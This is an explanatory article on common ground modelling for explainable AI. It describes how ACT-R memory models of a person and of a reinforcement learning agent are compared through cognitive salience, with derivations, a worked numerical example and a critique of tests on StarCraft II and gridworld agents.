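# Common ground modelling for explainable AI: comparing cognitive models of a person and an AI system

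## The claim that an explanation needs a model of the user as well as of the AI

Common ground modelling is a method in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to the people who use them. The method uses two computer models, one of the AI system and one of a person who does the same task. Both models have the same parts, so a researcher can compare what the AI and the person rely on and focus the explanation on the differences. Sterling Somers, Konstantinos Mitsopoulos and Christian Lebiere at Carnegie Mellon University, and Robert Thomson at the US Military Academy at West Point, developed the method from 2018 onwards with several colleagues.

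Their work belonged to COGLE (COmmon Ground Learning and Explanation), a project that the US defence research agency DARPA funded under its explainable AI program. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the program's goal as AI whose decisions end users can understand and trust to the right degree. PARC, a Xerox company, won the COGLE contract in 2017, and Printed Electronics Now (2017) reported that the project's key idea was common ground between the concepts people use and the capabilities a machine has learned. In the setting described in *Explaining Autonomous Drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021), AI-piloted drones carry supplies to field units in the mountains, and a user has to judge which drone suits a mission. The explanations improved those judgements only a little.

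### The same move for different reasons

A much smaller task shows the idea better. *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture* (Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2018) uses a mini-game in the strategy game StarCraft II. The player sends a unit to either an orange beacon or a green one, which is worth less. The unit walks in a straight line to wherever the player clicks, and the round ends when it touches either beacon. A competent player clicks the orange beacon if the path is clear and steers around the green one if it is in the way.

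The AI player was a reinforcement learning agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (Collins, 2024) defines reinforcement learning as learning how to behave from signals of how good or bad something is. The agent learned a cruder rule than the expert's and always clicked the most valuable beacon on the screen. Whenever a green beacon was in the way, the agent's unit ran into it and collected the small reward.

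When nothing is in the way, the expert and the agent both click orange. The expert knows that one beacon can block another and has seen that this one doesn't. Somers and colleagues concluded that the agent had no such category. Someone who watched only clear layouts would think that the agent plays as she does, until she saw a layout with green in the middle.

The usual explanation, a saliency map, would not correct the expert's mistake. A saliency map is a picture showing which pixels most affected a neural network's output. In a later paper, *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2019) describe two ways to make one: calculate how much a change in each pixel would affect the network's prediction, or alter part of the image and compare the new prediction with the old. On a clear layout, the map might highlight the orange beacon,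 and perhaps the green one too. But the expert also looked at both beacons, so the map would not contradict her belief that the agent checks the path.

A map or a replay of a blocked layout might do better, and a replay would certainly expose the failure. But to choose that layout, the explainer must already know what the user believes about the agent. In *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022) make the related complaint that a saliency map lets an analyst guess at the strategy but leaves her to work out why the highlighted features mattered and whether the system used them at all.

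### The argument in steps

The Carnegie Mellon group's proposed remedy relies on two tools from psychology, cognitive models and cognitive architectures. A cognitive model is a computer model of how a person makes decisions that researchers can run and check against behaviour. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, attention and action from which researchers build such models. The group used an architecture called ACT-R. In most of this work, they used only its memory mechanisms, together with instance-based learning, the theory that people decide by recalling past cases similar to the present one.

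Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture*, give the argument in its most general form. It has four steps:

1. Cast both the person and the AI as cognitive models.
2. Use the same mechanisms in both, so that the two are comparable.
3. Find where the two models diverge.
4. Explain the AI's behaviour through that divergence, in terms a person understands.

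An earlier workshop paper, *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), illustrates the first three steps. Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues recorded a person and a trained network playing the same game, in which the player must reach a target square guarded by a predator. They described every position in words a player would use (distance to the predator, angle to the goal) and loaded each set of recordings into its own copy of the memory model. Both players had learned to stand still near the predator, lure it out and dodge. Their approaches differed slightly, in a way a player can follow. The person tended to walk straight at the predator first, whereas the network approached diagonally.

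The second step matters most because it makes the two descriptions comparable. If a researcher described the network by its millions of weights and the person by an interview, the descriptions would differ everywhere, mostly because they were made in different ways. When both descriptions use the same features and the same rules of recall, the remaining differences should come mostly from how the two parties played.

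ACT-R is a theory of human memory, so an ACT-R model of the person may also be a claim about how she decides, but a model of the network can hardly be such a claim, because a trained network does not look up old games. Mitsopoulos and colleagues say explicitly that their 2020 models are meant to mimic behaviour. The comparison is therefore between two imitations in a common format, and its value depends on how closely each one reproduces the decisions of the person or network it represents.

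The fourth step is limited because people supply the human terms. In the 2018 paper, a subject matter expert is supposed to name the states and actions. If an agent relied on something that nobody had listed, the model could only omit it or attribute its effect to a listed feature that happened to vary with it.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for modelling the user, using the example of a household robot that stores an iced birthday cake on the patio. The owner asks why it put the cake outside. "To keep it cool" is true but doesn't help her, because she already knows that. She may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or she may know this but not have noticed how cold the patio is, or she may know both and think that a patio is no place for a cake. Each case calls for a different answer, and the robot cannot choose among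 them by inspecting only its own reasoning.

The robot could instead ask her what she expected, which Spillner and colleagues call the simplest approach. For cakes, asking is probably better than modelling her. It works less well where people can't say what they rely on, as is the case with much skill. A model built from recorded play does not depend on the player's ability to describe that skill. *Three levels at which the user's cognition can be represented*, a paper on software that helps people learn facts, argues that basing the user model on a theory of cognition makes it safer to infer a person's mental state from their behaviour, because such a model specifies how one leads to the other.

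### Three kinds of mismatch

Somers and colleagues list three situations in which an observer's knowledge differs from an agent's. The agent may find a solution that is optimal but unusual. It may fail to find a solution that an expert knows. Or the task may have so many features and possible actions that an expert cannot easily tell why the agent acted as it did.

When an agent is right but odd, the expert can learn from it, and the explanation should show which features led to its answer. The beacon agent is the opposite case. The expert needs to know what the agent lacks, and a list of the things it responds to cannot include that. "Blocking" has to come from a model of the expert, so the explanation needs this second model as well as a model of the agent.

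When the task is too complex, the expert may have no rival answer to compare with the agent's. A model of the user still matters, mainly because it represents how much she can take in. A deep reinforcement learning agent can respond to any number of features, and Somers and colleagues point out that an explanation that includes them all leaves the observer to find the important ones herself. They chose ACT-R partly because its built-in limits on human capacity would keep the explanations short.

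Comparing the models shows how the person and the AI differ, but not which is right. If the expert's choices depend on the path and the agent's do not, the comparison does not reveal whether the agent has missed a danger or correctly recognised that there is none. The score settles this in the beacon game, but harder tasks require argument. For this reason, Baber and colleagues insist that the person must be able to dispute the machine's view of the situation as well as accept it.

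### What the developers say the method is for

A public version of the method is available through XAITK, an online collection of explainable AI tools. XAITK's *Cognitive Models for Common Ground Modeling* describes the intended use as teams of people and machines, where the person takes part in the task or has a stake in it. According to its developers, the method can infer whether an explanation is needed, show how the AI's mental model (an inner picture of how something works, used to predict it) differs from the participant's, fit the result to the individual, and adapt as the participant learns the task.

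The first of these claims is the most ambitious, because most explanation systems either wait for a request or explain everything. Mitsopoulos and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a system with both models could anticipate the need for an explanation when the two models' predictions differ. This fits the view of Spillner and colleagues that people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them. But a trigger that compares only the predicted moves would miss the misunderstanding that already exists on a clear beacon layout, where expert and agent both click orange. To catch it, the system also has to compare how strongly each feature influences each model's choice. The group measures this with cognitive salience, which is how much a small change in one feature would change the model's answer.

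The page mentions only one application, a gridworld game like the one with the predator, and states only that more complex models "could be developed". It describes the method as a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which handles a new case using the most similar stored cases, and notes that the usual limitations of that approach apply. One of these is that the method has little basis for a prediction in situations unlike any it has stored. The method also needs a record of the person doing the task, which exists for a drone operator but usually not for someone whose loan application an AI has turned down.

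### Common ground in Clark's sense

The method's name uses a term from the study of language. The psychologist Herbert Clark, in *Common Ground* (2025), defines common ground as everything the members of a group know, believe, perceive or assume and take themselves to have in common. Happening to hold the same belief is not enough. In *Using Language* (1996), Clark imagines that he and his son both believe he will be home at six. Clark believes it because of a note he left, which his son never read, and his son believes it because of a different note, which Clark never received. Their beliefs match, but neither has good reason to think the other shares his belief.

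They lack a shared basis. Clark, following the philosopher David Lewis, counts a proposition as common ground in a group if some basis meets three conditions: everyone has information that the basis holds, the basis indicates to everyone that everyone has this information, and the basis indicates the proposition. For example, a spoken agreement to meet at noon meets all three conditions.

The modellers use "common ground" in a weaker sense, to mean a shared formal framework rather than shared beliefs. In the 2018 paper, the agent and its cognitive model "share a common ground" because both play the same game at the same time, one receiving numbers and the other symbols. By 2021, the cognitive models are the common ground between user and algorithm. In both cases, the researcher supplies the framework. Two models can have the same features and rules of recall and still differ in all their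 predictions, and the user may not know that either model exists.

Clark's other work on conversation suggests that people add to their common ground by checking. One speaks, the other says "yeah" or asks "what?", and they treat the thing as settled only after this check. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) proposes a military software agent that would keep three models: what it knows itself (Me), what its teammate probably knows (They), and what it takes the two of them to share (We). Common ground modelling offers only a version of Me and part of They. The We model would have to come from telling the person about the difference and finding out whether she has understood it.

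### How a person would act and what she expects of the AI

A user has two models that bear on an explanation. Her task model represents how she would do the task herself, and her model of the AI is what she believes the AI will do and why. A recording of her own play captures her task model, but whether the AI surprises her depends on her model of the AI.

How a user plays can differ from how she expects the agent to play. Suppose an expert has watched the beacon agent run into the green beacon ten times. She still steers around the beacon in her own games, but she now expects the agent to click orange. A system that compared her play with the agent's would find a large divergence and offer her an explanation she no longer needs. Now suppose a careless player always clicks orange herself but assumes that a computer would be cleverer. Her play matches the agent's, so the system finds nothing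 to explain, and she goes on trusting the agent to avoid the green beacon.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that people expect an AI to decide much as they would. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* makes this assumption about people who have seen no explanation. If it holds, the task model can substitute for the model of the AI, though it should do so best when a person first meets the system and less well as she gets to know it. This fits poorly with the promise on the XAITK page that the method adapts as the participant learns. More recordings of her play will track her growing skill at the task, but they may not show what she has learned about the AI.

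A researcher could capture the user's model of the AI more directly by having her predict the agent's next move and loading those predictions into the memory model in place of her own moves. The mechanism would be the same, but asking for predictions would interrupt her. This method would also be a closer test of Somers and colleagues' 2019 aim of letting the user build a mental model of the features the agent treats as most important.

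## How one memory model can represent both and show what each relies on

A researcher can start from the moves a person makes or from her guesses about the agent's next move. Either record then goes through the same five steps as a record of the AI's play:

1. Choose features of the situation that a person could name.
2. Record those features in each situation, together with the action that followed.
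3. Store each record as an instance, which is one remembered case.
4. Predict the action in a new situation by blending, which averages the stored actions and gives each instance a weight equal to its probability of recall.
5. Differentiate that prediction with respect to each feature, to find how much a small change in the feature would move it.

### Filling the memory

In the gridworld game with the predator, Mitsopoulos and colleagues described each position with eight numbers: the angle and distance to the goal, the angle and distance to the predator, and the distances to the four walls. Each instance also had five slots for the possible moves (left, right, up, down and standing still), with a 1 in the slot for the chosen move and a 0 in the others. One memory held 500 games by the network, and the other held 500 games by an expert human player, which Mitsopoulos and colleagues supplied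 themselves.

Each of the five moves has its own slot, so blending gives one number per move, which is the model's probability of choosing that move. If the researcher instead numbered the moves on a single scale, with "left" as 1, "right" as 2 and "up" as 3, a memory of "left" and a memory of "up" would average to "right". Somers and colleagues did use a single numbered scale for a simulated drone with 15 possible moves. They rounded an average of 6.8 to 7, which is reasonable only if neighbouring numbers stand for neighbouring directions.

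Filling a model's memory with someone's recorded behaviour is called tracing, and it is common in tutoring software. Mitsopoulos and colleagues loaded whole games at once, but a researcher can also trace a person while she plays. *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind* (Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which, after each trial, the software overwrites the model's own decision and outcome in the stored instance with what the person did and received. The model's next prediction then comes from her experience rather than from what the model would have done in her place. *A Novel Approach to Intrusion Detection Using a Cognitively-Inspired Algorithm* (Thomson, Cranford and colleagues, 2024) defines tracing in the same way and notes that it also works for an AI agent.

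The saliences of two models can be compared only if their memories store the same kind of answer. In ordinary instance-based learning, an instance includes the outcome, and the model picks the action with the best expected outcome. The models of game-playing agents store only the situation and the action, because they are meant to mimic the agents. The blended answer is therefore an expected number of points in the first kind of model and the probability of a move in the second, so their saliences are in different units.

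Common ground modelling represents a neural network by a list of cases, stored as instances in an ACT-R memory. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* compares such instances to the examples in a network's training set, except that a network compresses its examples into weights during training, while ACT-R keeps them and combines them at recall. The analogy is looser in common ground modelling because the memory is a second learner that copies the network's behaviour, so its instances record what the network did after training and not the examples it learned from.

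### From resemblance to a prediction

Each instance gets a match score, which is higher the more it resembles the current situation. Write fₖ for the current value of feature k and vᵢₖ for the value of that feature in instance i. The match score is

Mᵢ = Bᵢ + Σₖ MP · Sim(fₖ, vᵢₖ)

Sim is the similarity of the two values. In ACT-R it is 0 when they are identical and negative when they differ, so every mismatch lowers the score. The mismatch penalty, MP, determines how much the score drops. If MP were zero, similarity would have no effect and the model would give the same answer everywhere. A very large MP would make only the most similar instances count. Lebiere and colleagues used 1.0, and Thomson and colleagues used 2.5.

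Bᵢ is the base-level activation, which makes recent and frequent cases easier to recall. Its formula is

Bᵢ = ln Σⱼ tⱼ^(−r)

where tⱼ is the time since the jth occurrence of the case and r is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. A case that occurred once, one step ago, has a base level of 0. If it occurred once, four steps ago, the base level is −0.69. If it occurred at both times, the base level is 0.41. The group left this term out when it modelled reinforcement learning agents, for the reason that Cranford, Somers and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Salience of Features in Cyber-attacker Decision Making*, give: nobody has grounds to expect such an agent's memory to fade.

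The scores then compete for recall. The probability of recalling instance i is

Pᵢ = exp(Mᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Mⱼ/τ)

This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how evenly it spreads the probability across the instances. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the best match, and at a high one, the instances share it almost equally. ACT-R also adds random noise to each score so that recall varies from one occasion to the next, but the formulas here omit it.

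The last step is blending. Write vᵢ for the answer in instance i, such as a 1 for "wait". In its general form, blending finds the value V that makes the sum of Pᵢ · Sim(V, vᵢ)² as small as possible, so V is the best compromise among the stored answers. If the answers are numbers and similarity falls off in a straight line with distance, this means minimising Σᵢ Pᵢ(V − vᵢ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

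V = Σᵢ Pᵢ · vᵢ

which is an average of the stored answers, weighted by how likely the model is to recall each one.

### Deriving the salience

Cognitive salience is the derivative of V with respect to a feature. The stored answers don't change when the situation changes, so the feature can affect V only through the recall probabilities.

Suppose feature k goes up slightly. Write Dᵢ for the rate at which instance i becomes more similar to the situation, which is ∂Sim(fₖ, vᵢₖ)/∂fₖ. The match score of instance i then changes at the rate MP · Dᵢ. But an instance becomes likelier to be recalled only if its score rises faster than the average score, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Differentiating the softmax gives

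∂Pᵢ/∂fₖ = (MP/τ) · Pᵢ · (Dᵢ − Σⱼ PⱼDⱼ)

Multiplying each of these changes by the answer in that instance, and adding them up, gives the salience of feature k:

Sₖ = (MP/τ) · Σᵢ Pᵢ · (Dᵢ − Σⱼ PⱼDⱼ) · vᵢ

Anyone implementing the measure from the papers should check that the formula ends in vᵢ. Cranford and colleagues include this term, but it seems to be missing from the versions in Somers and colleagues' 2019 paper and in Thomson and colleagues' paper. Without it, the formula becomes Σᵢ PᵢDᵢ minus Σⱼ PⱼDⱼ, which is always zero. Both papers report nonzero saliences, so the error is almost certainly in the write-up and not in the calculation.

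The sum is a covariance. It measures whether the instances that are becoming more similar tend to hold higher answers than those that are becoming less similar. A feature can therefore have zero salience either because the similarity of every instance is changing at the same rate or because all the instances hold the same answer. No feature has any salience for an agent that always does the same thing, because all its instances hold the same answer.

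The sign of a feature's salience gives the direction of its effect. A negative salience for predator distance means that waiting becomes less likely as the predator gets further away. Cranford and colleagues use the absolute value to find which feature has the most influence. They also warn against reading salience as attention, since a person may look longest at a feature that doesn't affect her choice.

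### A constructed example

The following example uses invented numbers and a stripped-down version of the predator game. There are two features, predator distance d and goal angle g, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer is 1 for "wait" and 0 for "move". The settings are MP = 2, τ = 1 and B = 0, and the similarity of two values is minus the distance between them, Sim = −|f − v|. Each memory contains two instances:

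| Memory | Predator distance | Goal angle | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | wait |
| AI | 0.8 | 0.4 | move |
| Human | 0.2 | 0.4 | wait |
| Human | 0.2 | 0.9 | move |

The AI waited when the predator was near and moved when it was far. The person waited when the goal angle was small and moved when it was large. The new situation has a predator distance of 0.3 and a goal angle of 0.5.

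The AI's "wait" instance differs from the new situation by 0.1 on each feature, so its match score is 2 × (−0.1 − 0.1) = −0.4. Its "move" instance differs by 0.5 and 0.1 and scores −1.2. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, so the blended value for waiting is 0.69. The person's "wait" and "move" instances score −0.4 and −1.0, which gives a blended value of 0.65 for waiting. Both models predict waiting with nearly the same confidence.

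Differentiating then gives the salience of each feature. If the predator moves slightly further away, the situation becomes less like the AI's "wait" instance (D = −1) and more like its "move" instance (D = +1). The average of the two D values, weighted by recall, is −0.38, so the salience of predator distance is 2 × 0.69 × (−1 + 0.38) × 1 = −0.86. The "move" instance adds nothing to the sum because its answer is 0. For goal angle, both of the AI's instances have the same stored value, so they become less similar to the situation at the same rate and the salience is zero. The person's two instances share a predator distance but differ in goal angle, which gives a salience of zero for distance and −0.92 for angle.

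The salience profiles, meaning the saliences of all the features for one decision, are therefore completely different even though the predicted actions agree. A researcher who had only the profiles could predict where the two would part company. Moving the predator away should change the AI's choice and leave the person's alone, and moving the goal should do the opposite. The models behave in just this way:

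| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Blended value for waiting, first situation (0.3, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Salience of predator distance | −0.86 | 0 |
| Salience of goal angle | 0 | −0.92 |
| Blended value for waiting, predator further away (0.8, 0.5) | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Blended value for waiting, goal at a wider angle (0.3, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.27 |

This is the clear beacon layout again, but the profiles show the difference without anyone having to find a layout where the beacon is blocked. An explanation for this user might be: "The agent is waiting because the predator is close. It isn't taking the direction of the goal into account."

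Setting the base level to zero throughout can change the model's prediction. If the person's "wait" instance were four steps old and her "move" instance one step old, recency alone would lower her blended value in the first situation from 0.65 to 0.48, and the model would predict that she moves.

In the example, predator distance has no salience for the person because the predator happened to be at 0.2 in both of her recorded games. She may care about distance a great deal. The model's prediction that she would still wait with the predator at 0.8 is an extrapolation from games in which the predator was never far away. The formula gives zero both when someone ignores a feature and when the feature never varied in the recorded games. The remedy is to record play in which the features vary independently of each other, and to be suspicious of a zero for any feature that hardly varied.

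### Salience is local

A derivative describes small changes around one situation, but in this example it also happens to approximate a large change well. With a salience of −0.86, moving the predator by 0.5 should lower the AI's value by 0.43, and the actual fall is 0.46.

However, if the predator is at 0.1, closer than in any of the AI's recorded games, the salience of predator distance drops to zero, because moving the predator slightly further away makes the situation more similar to both of the AI's instances at the same rate. The AI's whole profile is then zero, even though the AI model still depends on distance and nothing else. The model's value for waiting is 0.77 at this distance and 0.23 with the predator at 0.8. A user who asked why the agent was standing still with a predator so close would be told that no feature had any influence.

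The straight-line similarity function causes this particular failure, and a curved one would make it less severe. A more general safeguard is to move each feature across its whole range and recompute the prediction, as in the last two rows of the table. This takes a little more computation and loses the simplicity of a single formula.

Straight-line similarity also has a kink wherever the current value equals a stored one, and the derivative doesn't exist there. Carnegie Mellon University's *PyACTUp version 2.2.4*, the manual for the software that implements the method, suggests using zero for the derivative at such points. With the predator at exactly 0.8, this convention gives the AI a salience of −0.36, compared with −0.71 just below 0.8 and zero just above 0.8. Researchers will seldom land on a kink with a continuous feature, but when a yes-or-no feature is coded as 0 or 1, such as whether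 one beacon blocks another, every possible value is a kink, so the convention affects every salience of that feature.

### Salience depends on the scale

Salience values have units (change in the answer per unit of the feature), and the researcher chooses those units. Thomson and colleagues, however, state that the values are relative and have "no interpretable units". Suppose the board in the example is ten squares long and the researcher measures predator distance in squares, dividing by ten inside the similarity function so that the predictions stay the same. The AI's salience for distance becomes −0.086 per square, which is ten times smaller than before, although the agent has not changed. This could easily change the ranking of features.

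If she forgets to divide by ten, the model itself changes. A mismatch of five squares counts ten times as much, the AI's value for waiting rises to 0.9997, and the salience of distance shrinks to about −0.001. The AI still waits for the same reason, but the "move" instance is so improbable that a small change in distance has almost no effect.

Researchers have to make such choices when they model real data. Thomson and colleagues modelled network traffic whose features included fractions, large counts and categories. They used a linear similarity with a scaling factor of 0.1 for the fractions, a similarity based on the logarithm of the ratio for the counts, and a fixed penalty of −1 for any difference in category. Lebiere and colleagues set the penalty for a different action at −10. These choices are sensible enough, but none comes from the person or the AI whose decisions the model is supposed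 to explain.

The overall settings have a similar effect. Lebiere and colleagues found that their model's performance was largely insensitive to its parameters. Salience may be more sensitive, because MP/τ multiplies every salience value. In the example, halving MP leaves both models choosing to wait, with values of 0.60 and 0.57, but cuts the saliences almost in half, to −0.48 and −0.49. A researcher can therefore compare the sizes of the saliences in two models only if both use the same settings.

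### Salience covers only the features in the model

Listing more features can account for an unlisted influence, but salience is harder to interpret when the features depend on each other. The eight features in the gridworld study include the distances to the left and right walls, which always add up to the same number on a board of fixed width. The salience of one distance is the effect of changing it while the other stays fixed, but no player can make such a move. The calculation may also split the influence of the player's horizontal position between the two distances, so that each looks less important than the position is.

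The salience profile can also omit a feature that determines the decision. PyACTUp requires an exact match on any feature that has no similarity function, discards all instances that differ on it, and reports salience only for the remaining features. If a researcher required an exact match on the type of mission, for instance, the drone's behaviour could depend completely on the mission, yet the explanation would not include it.

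The method can use abstract features, which is an advantage. Somers and colleagues included "blocking" as a feature of the StarCraft game, although the agent received no such input. They worked it out from the true state of the game and recorded it alongside the agent's choices. Its salience therefore measures whether the agent behaved as if it had the concept. This is useful to know, but it can't establish what the network represents internally.

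### Salience describes the model

The salience formula applies to the AI or the person only to the extent that the memory model reproduces their decisions (its fidelity).

Mitsopoulos and colleagues built their two gridworld models from 80% of the recorded moves and tested them on the remaining 20%. The model of the network predicted about 85% of the network's moves, and the model of the person predicted about 75% of hers. The researchers argue that these figures understate the fit, because going left and then down reaches the same square as going down and then left. When the models played the game themselves, each reached the goal in 94% of games, compared with 100% for the network and 98% for the person. This is good evidence that the models learned how to win, though a model can win as often as its target by a somewhat different route. The models' average paths towards the goal are stronger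 evidence of fit, because they closely followed those of the players they imitated.

A model can predict the right actions and still have the wrong derivatives. In the constructed example, if a researcher mistakenly used the person's memory as the model of the AI, it would correctly predict that the AI waits in the first situation. But it would explain this by the goal angle, which has no influence on the AI. Only a test with the predator further away would reveal the error. A test of fidelity therefore needs situations in which each feature changes while the others stay fixed, and a random fifth of ordinary play may contain few of these.

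The gridworld study also presents saliences only for the model of the network, so it does not make the comparison that the method allows. Mitsopoulos and colleagues write that they "expect similar saliences" from the model of the person. They may well be right, but the two players approached the predator differently, and comparing their salience profiles would have been the natural way to look for the reason.

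### Deciding how different two profiles are

To trigger an explanation automatically, a system needs a measure of the gap between two profiles and a threshold above which the gap is worth mentioning. The 2019 paper, Thomson and colleagues' paper, the two papers from 2020 and the PyACTUp manual all lack a standard distance between profiles. Cranford and colleagues come closest. They plotted each simulated player by the relative size of three saliences and grouped the players by whichever was largest, which sorts players into types but doesn't measure how far apart two of them are.

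Profiles can be compared in several ways, which measure different things. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the profiles in the example is 1.25. It reflects both which features matter and how strongly, so it has all the problems of scale. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the profiles and is zero here, the value for two profiles with nothing in common. A distance between absolute values would be a mistake for this purpose because it would ignore the signs. A player who waits when the predator is near and a player who waits when it is far could have saliences of −0.86 and +0.86, which have the same absolute value even though the strategies are opposites.

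PyACTUp settles part of this choice by rescaling every profile to a length of 1, so the AI's profile in the example becomes (−1, 0) and the person's (0, −1). This removes the effect of MP/τ and makes profiles from different models easier to compare, but it also hides whether the features had any influence. In one of Somers and colleagues' tests, the saliences were on the order of 10⁻⁸, which they took as a sign that no feature influenced the agent's choice. After rescaling, such a profile would look as strong as any other. A researcher who uses the software's profiles should therefore look at how much the prediction changes when she varies the features.

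By default, PyACTUp adds fresh random noise each time it calculates how easily an instance comes to mind, so the same memory can give slightly different profiles for the same situation. The threshold for a meaningful gap between the person and the AI therefore has to be larger than the gap between two profiles of the same memory.

A researcher who has both models can also run them on thousands of situations and list the ones where the predicted actions differ. This search doesn't need salience or a distance between profiles, and it finds disagreements however far they are from the current situation. Salience is then useful for choosing which feature to mention in the explanation. Using salience also takes less work when the system has only the current situation and no simulator to generate others.

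### The software and its nearest-neighbour limits

PyACTUp is a small, free Python library that implements part of ACT-R's memory. Carnegie Mellon University maintains it, and the current release is 2.2.5. XAITK recommends it as the simplest way to try common ground modelling. The researcher creates one memory for the AI and one for the person, adds the recorded instances to each, and supplies a similarity function and its derivative for every feature. A single command then returns the blended value and the salience profile.

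The same command can also return instance salience, which measures how much each stored case influences the answer. In the constructed example, the AI's "wait" instance pulls the blended value up and its "move" instance pulls it down by the same amount. A system could use this measure to give a different kind of explanation, showing the user the earlier game that contributed most to the prediction.

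PyACTUp lets a researcher weight features so that a mismatch on one counts for more than a mismatch on another. DDM Lab's *Internals*, which documents an instance-based learning package built on PyACTUp, describes the same option. By the chain rule, a feature's salience should then be multiplied by its weight. The formula in the PyACTUp manual omits the weight, so anyone who uses unequal weights should check whether the code includes it.

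The other is the decay setting. When the same situation and action recur, PyACTUp strengthens the existing instance instead of adding a copy, and it tracks the count through the base level. Setting decay to "None" turns off the base level, so the count is lost. If an agent waits 99 times and moves once in exactly the same situation, the memory then holds two equally strong instances and predicts waiting with a probability of 0.5. Setting decay to zero avoids this, because the base level then depends on frequency but not recency. At a temperature of 1, the predicted probability of waiting is 0.99.

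XAITK's label of k-nearest neighbour is slightly imprecise, because that method uses only a fixed number of the closest cases, whereas blending gives every instance some weight. Statisticians would call blending kernel regression. The two methods have much the same practical limits, one of which is that common cases outweigh rare ones. In a game where a player stands still once and walks a dozen times, the walking instances may outweigh the single instance of standing still, which is the decision of most interest. Thomson and colleagues dealt with this by storing equal numbers of cases from each category of attack, and as many cases of normal traffic as of all the attacks combined. This improves predictions for rare cases, but the memory no longer reflects how often each kind of case occurs.

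Computation is another limit. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of instances, according to Thomson and colleagues, and earlier cognitive models kept it manageable by storing only the most useful ones. Irrelevant features are also a problem, because each adds mismatches to the match score and can make a similar case seem dissimilar.

The model's most serious limit is that it gives answers with apparent confidence in situations that resemble nothing in its memory, because the recall probabilities always add up to 1, even when every instance is a poor match. In the example, the AI's value for waiting is 0.23 both with the predator at 0.8, where the memory contains a relevant case, and with the predator at 1.0, where it contains none. As a partial remedy, PyACTUp lets the researcher set a minimum activation and returns no answer if no instance reaches it. She has to choose that minimum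 herself, and if she sets it too high, the model will return no answer in the unusual situations where a user is most likely to want an explanation.

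## Tests on AI agents whose faults were already known

A model can predict an agent's moves correctly but explain them wrongly. One way to check the explanation is to model an agent with a known fault and see whether the model reveals it. In 2018, Somers and colleagues did this with the StarCraft II agent that never walks around a green beacon to reach an orange one. They wanted to know whether the agent recognised a blocked path but didn't know how to go around it, or failed to distinguish blocked layouts from clear ones.

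### Expert answers attached to the agent's network activity

The expert's knowledge had four categories: click green when only green is present, click orange when only orange is present, click orange when both are present and the path is clear, and go around when green is in the way. The agent played 50 two-minute games while the researchers recorded the activity of one layer of its network as lists of 256 numbers. Each instance in the model's memory held one of these lists, the true layout, and the action that the expert, not the agent, would take there. At the start, no instance paired a blocked layout with a click on orange, although the agent always clicks orange.

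For each new layout, the model compared the agent's current 256 numbers with the stored lists, ignoring the layout labels. It returned the action attached to the single closest match instead of blending. It then saved a new instance containing the current activity, the true layout and the action it had just retrieved. If the network's activity in a blocked layout was closest to its activity in a clear one, the model would return "click orange" and create a category that the expert didn't have.

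Somers and colleagues limited each category to ten instances and chose ones whose activity was far apart. They ran the model 100 times, with 10 episodes in each run and about 25 random layouts in each episode, which makes roughly 25,000 predictions. The model predicted the agent's action correctly 70.09% of the time. Its answers varied greatly with the layout:

| Layout | What the agent does | Model answers green (%) | Model answers orange (%) | Model answers go around (%) |
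|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green only | Clicks green | 99.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Orange only | Clicks orange | 3.63 | 88.39 | 7.98 |
| Both, path clear | Clicks orange | 0.18 | 49.04 | 50.80 |
| Both, path blocked | Clicks orange | 0.17 | 36.04 | 63.88 |

The paper's text gives 89.39% for the orange-only layouts, while its table gives 88.39%. The table is probably right, because the three percentages in that row add up to exactly 100%.

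### Why poor predictions count as evidence

The expert's answer is wrong for this agent whenever the path is blocked, so the model is right there only when it confuses a blocked layout with a clear one. If the layer separated the two perfectly, the model would output "go around" in every blocked layout and score 0%, and it would score 100% in clear ones. If the layer did not separate them at all, the closest instance would be equally likely to come from a blocked or a clear layout, and the model would score about 50% in both. The actual scores, 36% in blocked layouts and 49% in clear ones, are much closer to those expected with no separation.

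The model formed and often used two new categories. One was a blocked path with a click on orange, which Somers and colleagues had predicted. The other was a clear path with "go around", which they say they had not originally expected, although their table marks it as expected. Neither category should have formed if the agent recognised blocked paths but couldn't get past them, because its activity in blocked layouts would have resembled only its activity in other blocked layouts. This confusion between blocked and clear paths, in both directions, is their main reason for concluding that the agent lacks the category "blocking".

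However, the two rows differ slightly, as the model answered "go around" 13 percentage points more often when the path was blocked. Working back from the percentages, there were about 4,000 blocked layouts and twice as many clear ones. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though layouts within a run share a memory and are not fully independent. The layer may weakly encode whether the path is blocked. It may also encode something correlated with blocking, such as distance, because the green beacon can only be in the way if the orange one is further away.

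The way the model adapts also pushes its answers towards chance. It stores the action it retrieved and is never given the agent's actual action, so its mistakes are added to its memory. In nearly every run it created about ten instances of each new category, which seems to be the maximum. Its memory then held about as many blocked layouts labelled "click orange" as "go around", and the same was true of clear layouts. A layer that distinguished blocked from clear layouts only moderately well could therefore score near 50%. The model's answers before it had added any instances would be a cleaner measure, but the paper reports only the totals.

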